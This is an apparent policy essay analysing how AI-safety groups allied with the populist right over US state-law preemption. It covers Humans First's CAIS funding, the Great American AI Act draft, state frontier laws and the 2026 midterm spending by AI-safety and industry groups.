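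Opponents alleged manipulation anyway. In November 2025 David Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a network funded by billionaires in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors support many AI-safety groups. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced his $1 billion funding figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and found that much of their money came from a few donors. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. As further evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

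Billionaires have funded work on AI risk, but their money does not explain the public's distrust of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If their money had shaped public opinion, extinction would probably rank much higher among people's worries. Open Philanthropy said that it supported nonpartisan work on the risks and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern.

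### The case of Humans First

Humans First did not yet exist when Sacks made that charge. It has since become a good test of Leicht's warning, because people from an AI-safety group did set out to build a popular movement, including on the populist right.

The fullest independent account is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. By May 2025 Joe Allen, then at *War Room*, was using the phrase "Humans First" to sum up his views. That summer, he says, he began discussing an organisation with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and has a lobbying arm. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California in January 2026. NBC News, which Transformer cites, reported that CAIS had incubated the group and lent it money. By early 2024, Open Philanthropy had given CAIS more than $10.5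 million.

Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan group, with a left wing led by Alex McCoy and a right wing led by Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Brendan Steinhauser had recommended Kremer when CAIS staff asked him and others who might lead the right wing.

In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel called Humans First "a censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised as something conservatives could support. He said that its Instagram account had shown almost only staff of EA-aligned organisations. Schachtel had an interest in discrediting the group, since he is a policy adviser at Innovation Council Action and Transformer counts him among the accelerationists. Sacks shared an article by Schachtel making the case against Humans First and repeated the charge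 of a "censorship power play".

Schachtel was right about who incorporated the group, where they worked and who had funded their employer. Transformer confirms all of this, and its evidence is stronger because Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. But Schachtel was wrong to say that the Future of Life Institute helped make Allen a co-founder. He relied on reports that the institute had invited Allen to its meetings, whereas Allen says Humans First grew out of his talks with CAIS. Schachtel also conceded that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's doubts about AI might well be genuine, and said the organisers had "harvested" these views rather than created them, which falls far short of describing a fake movement.

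He offered little evidence for the censorship charge. The group's May 2026 letter was about approving dangerous models, and Kremer herself accuses technology companies of having silenced conservatives. The link to CAIS was also no secret by then. At a town hall in New York in March, an organiser told a Spitfire News reporter who asked about funding that CAIS had incubated the group.

Geoffrey Miller, a member of Humans First, called Sacks's attack a misrepresentation and urged effective altruists to fight back harder against officials who smear them. He said he had no time that week for a detailed rebuttal, so he did not address the facts about the founding. Kremer told the Washington Examiner, for *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she did not know him. That may be true, but a group his foundation had funded lent Humans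 First its starting money. Kremer later told Transformer that the loan was still unpaid but would not give the amount.

In April, a month after the New York meeting, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair. She said this was because the left and right speak to their supporters too differently to share an organisation. According to Transformer, criticism on X and in private conversations in Washington also played a significant part, since the critics included people Trump listens to. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan group, left. The change did not satisfy the critics. Nathan Leamer, of Leading the Future's advocacy arm, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille.

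Outside Washington, hardly anyone seemed to mind the funding. In July, more than thirty people joined a protest that Humans First co-hosted against a data centre in New Jersey. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and few knew anything about the organisation beyond its name. More than 60 Trump allies had also signed its May letter. Leicht was right that opponents would find the funding and use it, but wrong if he thought this would make all the support worthless. The damage was greatest among Washington insiders, which is serious for a group that wants to change federal law.

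It is harder to blame Humans First for attacks on the rest of the field. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking EA for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). That month Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a hostile report, compared AI-safety experts to the people it blames for censorship on social media. It criticised METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, mainly because METR's chief executive had supported open borders and because METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute with large federal funding. The report could have made both complaints even if Humans First had never existed.

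Safety groups have given their opponents other grounds for criticism. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce online content about AI safety, and some creators who have worked with the movement post mostly about other subjects. Paying for videos is ordinary advocacy, but it weakens the claim that public concern is entirely spontaneous.

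### Vague words and party labels

Some safety advocates on LessWrong worry about "conflationary alliances", in which people unite around a word that each of them understands differently. One of them argued that the policies that would really help are drastic, such as an agreement with China to pause frontier development, and that governments will adopt them only if they understand that companies are trying to build machines more capable than any human. Part of the worry is that advocates who talk about other harms to win allies could fail to make that point to the public.

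Humans First's town hall in New York showed how such an alliance can go wrong. According to Spitfire News, nearly everyone in the room raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance concerned them. But the organisers supported Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights, which would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. Enforcing that would probably mean checking every user's age, often through identity documents, which would add to the data collection that worried the audience. Everyone there could agree to put "humans first" because nobody had to choose between protecting children and protecting privacy.

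Defenders of the coalition usually reply that partners need to agree only on the policy. That works when the policy has been written down, as in Hawley's bill. But Leicht expects partners to start disagreeing once the text is precise, so the reply holds only for demands they still share after drafting.

Another objection is that the coalition could make AI safety a partisan issue. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a LessWrong essay, draws a lesson from climate change, which became partisan in the United States even though campaigners presented it as a threat to everyone's children. The essay attributes this to industries that worked for decades to brand climate policy as left-wing, and to activists who helped them by taking positions on every other cause. It recommends that AI-safety groups stay out of unrelated disputes and cultivate champions in both parties. This supports working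 with conservatives, as long as AI safety does not become a conservative cause.

One reader objected that the left already wants to restrain AI, while the right mostly wants to help industry and win wars, so courting both sides makes no sense. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI does not work, which is a poor basis for fearing it, and that Republicans would hold power until at least 2028. Both were generalising about large, divided parties. Voters in the two parties differed little in their concern about AI. In a 2025 Pew poll that Transformer cites, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

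Appeals designed for one side can put off the other. At a debate in Dallas in September 2026, Allen likened AI systems to immigrants and said they were "out of control", as Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* reported. The comparison may work on a conservative audience, but many progressives would find it offensive. Before the New Jersey protest, some progressives wrote to the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, that Humans First's conservative ties worried them. She went ahead, and the protest drew people from both parties. The national organisation has found it harder to keep both sides. McCoy left during the split, and by late summer the left-wing group had still not named a director.

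### Lending standing to Bannon and his allies

Some people object on moral grounds that sharing a platform with Bannon or Kremer makes such figures more respectable, whatever the alliance achieves on AI. Few named critics have made this argument in print. The progressives who wrote privately to Spaziani came close to it, mentioning white nationalism, immigration enforcement and attacks on women's rights.

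The Spitfire News report on the New York town hall comes closest to making this case in print. It notes that Bannon went to jail for refusing to testify about the attempt to overturn the 2020 election, and that Kremer helped organise the 6 January rally, but it objects mainly to giving such people's allies more power. Democrats may supply the votes for a law on AI, but the Trump administration would enforce it, and governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida could control enforcement in the states. The report cites Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act as a warning, because she has strongly hinted that she wants it to keep children from information about being transgender.

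McCoy told the audience that he had made "weird bedfellows" in this fight, including people he agrees with on practically nothing else. That is a reason to cooperate on a single issue, but does not address the worry about enforcement. A better response would be to write laws that leave officials little discretion, for example by having independent auditors judge models against published standards.

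How far the moral objection applies depends on what the safety groups did. In 2025 they campaigned at the same time as Bannon, who already had his audience and needed nothing from them. In 2026 people at CAIS helped to find a conservative leader for Humans First, which CAIS had founded and lent money to. The person they found had helped organise the 6 January rally. Anyone who thinks her part in those events should disqualify her from public leadership has a much stronger complaint about Humans First than about the campaign against the moratorium.

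## What later events show about the coalition

Most of the arguments about the coalition date from when it had won only the Senate vote against the moratorium. Since then, Republican leaders have twice tried to revive preemption, and AI-safety donors have spent millions of dollars on Republican candidates.

### The second attempt at preemption

Republicans made their first new attempt within five months. In November 2025, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), they were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, which few members like to vote against. Trump, who had kept quiet about the summer compromise, publicly asked for the measure. Many of the same conservatives objected anyway, including Greene and Governor Sanders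 of Arkansas. In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for it, and Congress passed the bill without it.

This was in one respect a harder test than the 99–1 vote, because the populists were opposing something Trump had endorsed. But the defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats might have been able to keep the clause out alone. The coalition was also trying to block something again, which is the kind of fight Leicht had always said it could win.

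Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money, which Cruz had also tried to use as leverage. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or a state dropped them.

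In the same order, Trump asked his advisers for a federal bill to override conflicting state laws. He wanted it to spare state laws on child safety and most state rules on data centres, two subjects that many of the coalition's members care about. He did not ask for an exemption for laws on frontier developers. Such a bill would tempt the child-safety groups to stop fighting, much as the exemptions had briefly tempted Blackburn.

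Blackburn was soon working on a federal bill. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), her TRUMP America AI Act seeks to write into law the national framework Trump had called for. A bill that did so faithfully would override at least some state laws. She had left room for this in her statement after the July vote. She and the safety groups had agreed that the 2025 text was bad, but they had not agreed that states should keep their powers permanently.

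### What the states did with the time

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first frontier safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who report dangers. In December Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois had a third such law by June 2026, according to a document from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that Roll Call described in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress has not overridden any of the three.

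The House version of the moratorium would have stopped these states from enforcing their laws until 2035. The effect of the Senate compromise is less certain, since California might have given up the broadband money to keep its law. Even so, legislators would have had less reason to spend months on a law that their state might have to suspend.

All three states have Democratic governors. The Republican officials who defended the states' right to regulate AI in 2025 mostly wanted it for other purposes, such as protecting children. So the populist right helped preserve a right that Democrats then used to regulate frontier developers. This suggests that the coalition was useful against preemption, but it does not show that conservatives wanted the laws that followed.

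The state laws also changed the debate in Washington. In 2025 the moratorium's sponsors offered no federal safety rules in return for preemption. A year later, members of both parties proposed a federal version of the state laws on frontier AI.

### The Great American AI Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published their 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 with two more members from each party. Two days earlier, Trump had ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. His order was much weaker than the compulsory testing and approval that Bannon and dozens of other Trump allies had asked for in May.

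The draft targets frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each would have to publish a safety framework explaining whether its models could pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. California's law uses similar thresholds. The framework would also have to explain how the company protects unreleased model weights, responds to serious incidents, and handles models that might evade oversight while the company uses them internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would also face audits twice a year.

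In return, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies use or deploy AI. Trahan's office listed some of the laws states would lose, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. But as Roll Call pointed out, the text does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

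This was close to the exchange Leicht had recommended in 2025, and the audits went further than the disclosure rules Ball had drafted. Safety groups still rejected the draft. Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum that states had set into a maximum. He said states had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts, and that existing state laws did far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

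Carson's objection is stronger than Steinhauser's comparison. If a new danger appeared in the way companies train their models, only Congress could respond for the next three years, and Congress is slow. Steinhauser's comparison is less convincing because most state laws on child safety concern the use of AI, which the draft left to the states. The safety groups argued that the preemption would reach further in practice than its wording suggests, and they may have been right. For example, if a state required chatbots to refuse certain requests from children, a company that had to retrain its model to comply could argue in court that the state was regulating development.

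ARI had begun advertising against the plan in Massachusetts earlier that week, before Trahan published the text. The advertisements urged her to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". In *The Flood*, an essay written the following month, Leicht complained that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements may have suited ARI's partners, but they poorly described a draft that preserved state laws on the use of AI and added audits of the companies ARI worries about most.

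According to Leicht, the groups had made two bets. They expected public concern and state laws to bring them better offers later, so they wanted to defeat early ones. They had also tied themselves to the alliance that beat the moratorium, and most of its members would never trade preemption for narrow safety rules. He considered neither bet unreasonable. He admitted that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass.

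Leicht worried most that the next politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition on, say, copyright or privacy might see what happened to Trahan and keep quiet. He feared that safety groups would end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". He expected employees of AI companies to have a lot of money to donate once those companies went public, and he wanted them to fund many separate safety groups, each able to speak to a different part of the political spectrum. Any law will need support from people who disagree about almost everything else, and a single cluster of groups is easy for opponents to attack.

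So far, the bet that time would bring better terms looks reasonable. Within a year, members of Congress went from offering nothing in return for preemption to offering requirements for published safety plans and audits. But Congress has enacted none of these requirements. In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but doubted that they would act quickly.

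Leicht's claim about the alliance has some support too, since safety groups that had reason to like half of the draft joined unions in opposing it. But the opposition in June came largely from safety groups and the left, so it is weak evidence of what the populist right would accept. Some populists support federal safety rules that leave state laws in place, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows. Nobody has yet found enough votes for such rules without offering the industry preemption in return.

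### Sanders, Bannon and China

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought Bernie Sanders and Bannon to the same stage in Washington, at an event it called the Pro-Human Assembly. Both attacked the power of technology companies, and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Sanders said AI regulation was neither progressive nor conservative, and announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

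Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi (2026) concluded that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those should be.

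The two positions are compatible in principle. During the Cold War the United States restricted exports to the Soviet Union and signed arms-control treaties with it. A government that wanted to pause at home might also find export controls useful for slowing its rival in the meantime. But China would probably want something in exchange for a pause, and access to chips is an obvious request. A treaty would also need the support of two thirds of the Senate, including many Republicans whose voters listen to Bannon. He could help pass a domestic safety law and then fight the international agreement that many safety advocates consider necessary.

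### Backing Republicans in the midterms

The groups also tried to win over Republicans with money. Public First Action is a non-profit that Carson founded with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The non-profit is tied to three super PACs, of which one supports Democrats, one supports Republicans, and one is bipartisan.

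In July Public First Action announced a $15 million project for Republicans. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the project began with more than $7 million in advertising for Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Byron Donalds, a congressman running for governor of Florida. Later advertisements were to support a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on chips and sensitive technology, and members of Congress who had worked to keep preemption out of the defence bill. The project would also pay for polls of conservative opinion on AI.

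This was only partly an investment in the populist right. Hawley belongs to it, but his seat was not up for election in 2026. Many Republicans who have no quarrel with the AI companies want to keep chips from China. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, was also putting $5 million into Donalds's campaign. Either at least one of the two networks was wrong about him, or he had persuaded both that he would be useful.

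The Democrats whom Public First backed in the November midterms won, according to Gage. They included Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado, and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. Among the Republicans it backed, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida lost, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Gage concluded that backing Republicans who share populist worries about large technology companies had not worked.

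Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), a tracker of the network's Republican super PAC, shows about $4.2 million spent in support of the four losing candidates, out of $7.9 million in total. It also lists $2.6 million for three Republicans whom Gage does not mention, Celeste Maloy, Kevin Hern and John Cowan. So "mostly lost" describes the races Gage counted, and the full record may be less one-sided.

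It was also a terrible year for Republican candidates. Democrats won control of both chambers, flipping more than 40 House seats and taking Senate seats in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. Marques lost in a district that had been redrawn to favour his party, as White reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Five races in such a year cannot show whether supporting AI safety helps or hurts a Republican, because they don't allow a comparison between candidates in similar districts who differed on AI.

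The industry's results suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive general-election races and lost all three. Its largest bet was on Darline Graham, who lost the Senate race in South Carolina to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) cites a Fortune count showing that most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. Susan Collins, who had joined Blackburn's amendment to strike the moratorium, lost her seat in Maine even though a pro-industry group spent $810,000 to support her.

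The same caution applies to the Democrats' wins. Public First spent the most on Alex Bores, a Democrat and co-author of the RAISE Act, who lost his primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. He had about $15 million of Public First's support, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to stop him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. He told both companies behind the spending that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", as Fortune (2026) reported. Leicht thought that such fights were scaring politicians away from AI altogether, and that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position.

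Republican primaries are a slightly better test than the general election, because Democratic gains do not affect them. Public First did well in them. By July every candidate it had supported except Bores had won, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Much of the money for its Republicans went into these contests, including all $960,000 for Marques. Backing from an AI-safety network therefore did not stop Republicans from winning nominations, but the money may not be why they won, since the network may have chosen candidates who were already favourites.

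Other groups had better records by opposing Republicans. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two super PACs that want to make the AI industry's money a political liability, targeted ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage warned against reading much into this, because most of the targets were Republicans. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, which is stronger evidence that opposition to the industry crosses party lines. But people often vote against data centres because of electricity bills or water, so these votes are weak evidence of support for auditing frontier models.

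In one poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the strength of AI's effect on the results as unclear, because more voters named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hendrycks had reason to claim a victory, since he runs CAIS, which helped to start Humans First.

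### Preemption in December 2026

No federal law broadly preempts state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order threatens states with lawsuits and lost funding, and the Great American AI Act remains a proposal. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

From January, Democratic leaders will be able to keep a bare moratorium from reaching a vote in either chamber, so the populist right will matter less for stopping preemption than it did in 2025. It could still matter for passing a frontier safety law, which will probably need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
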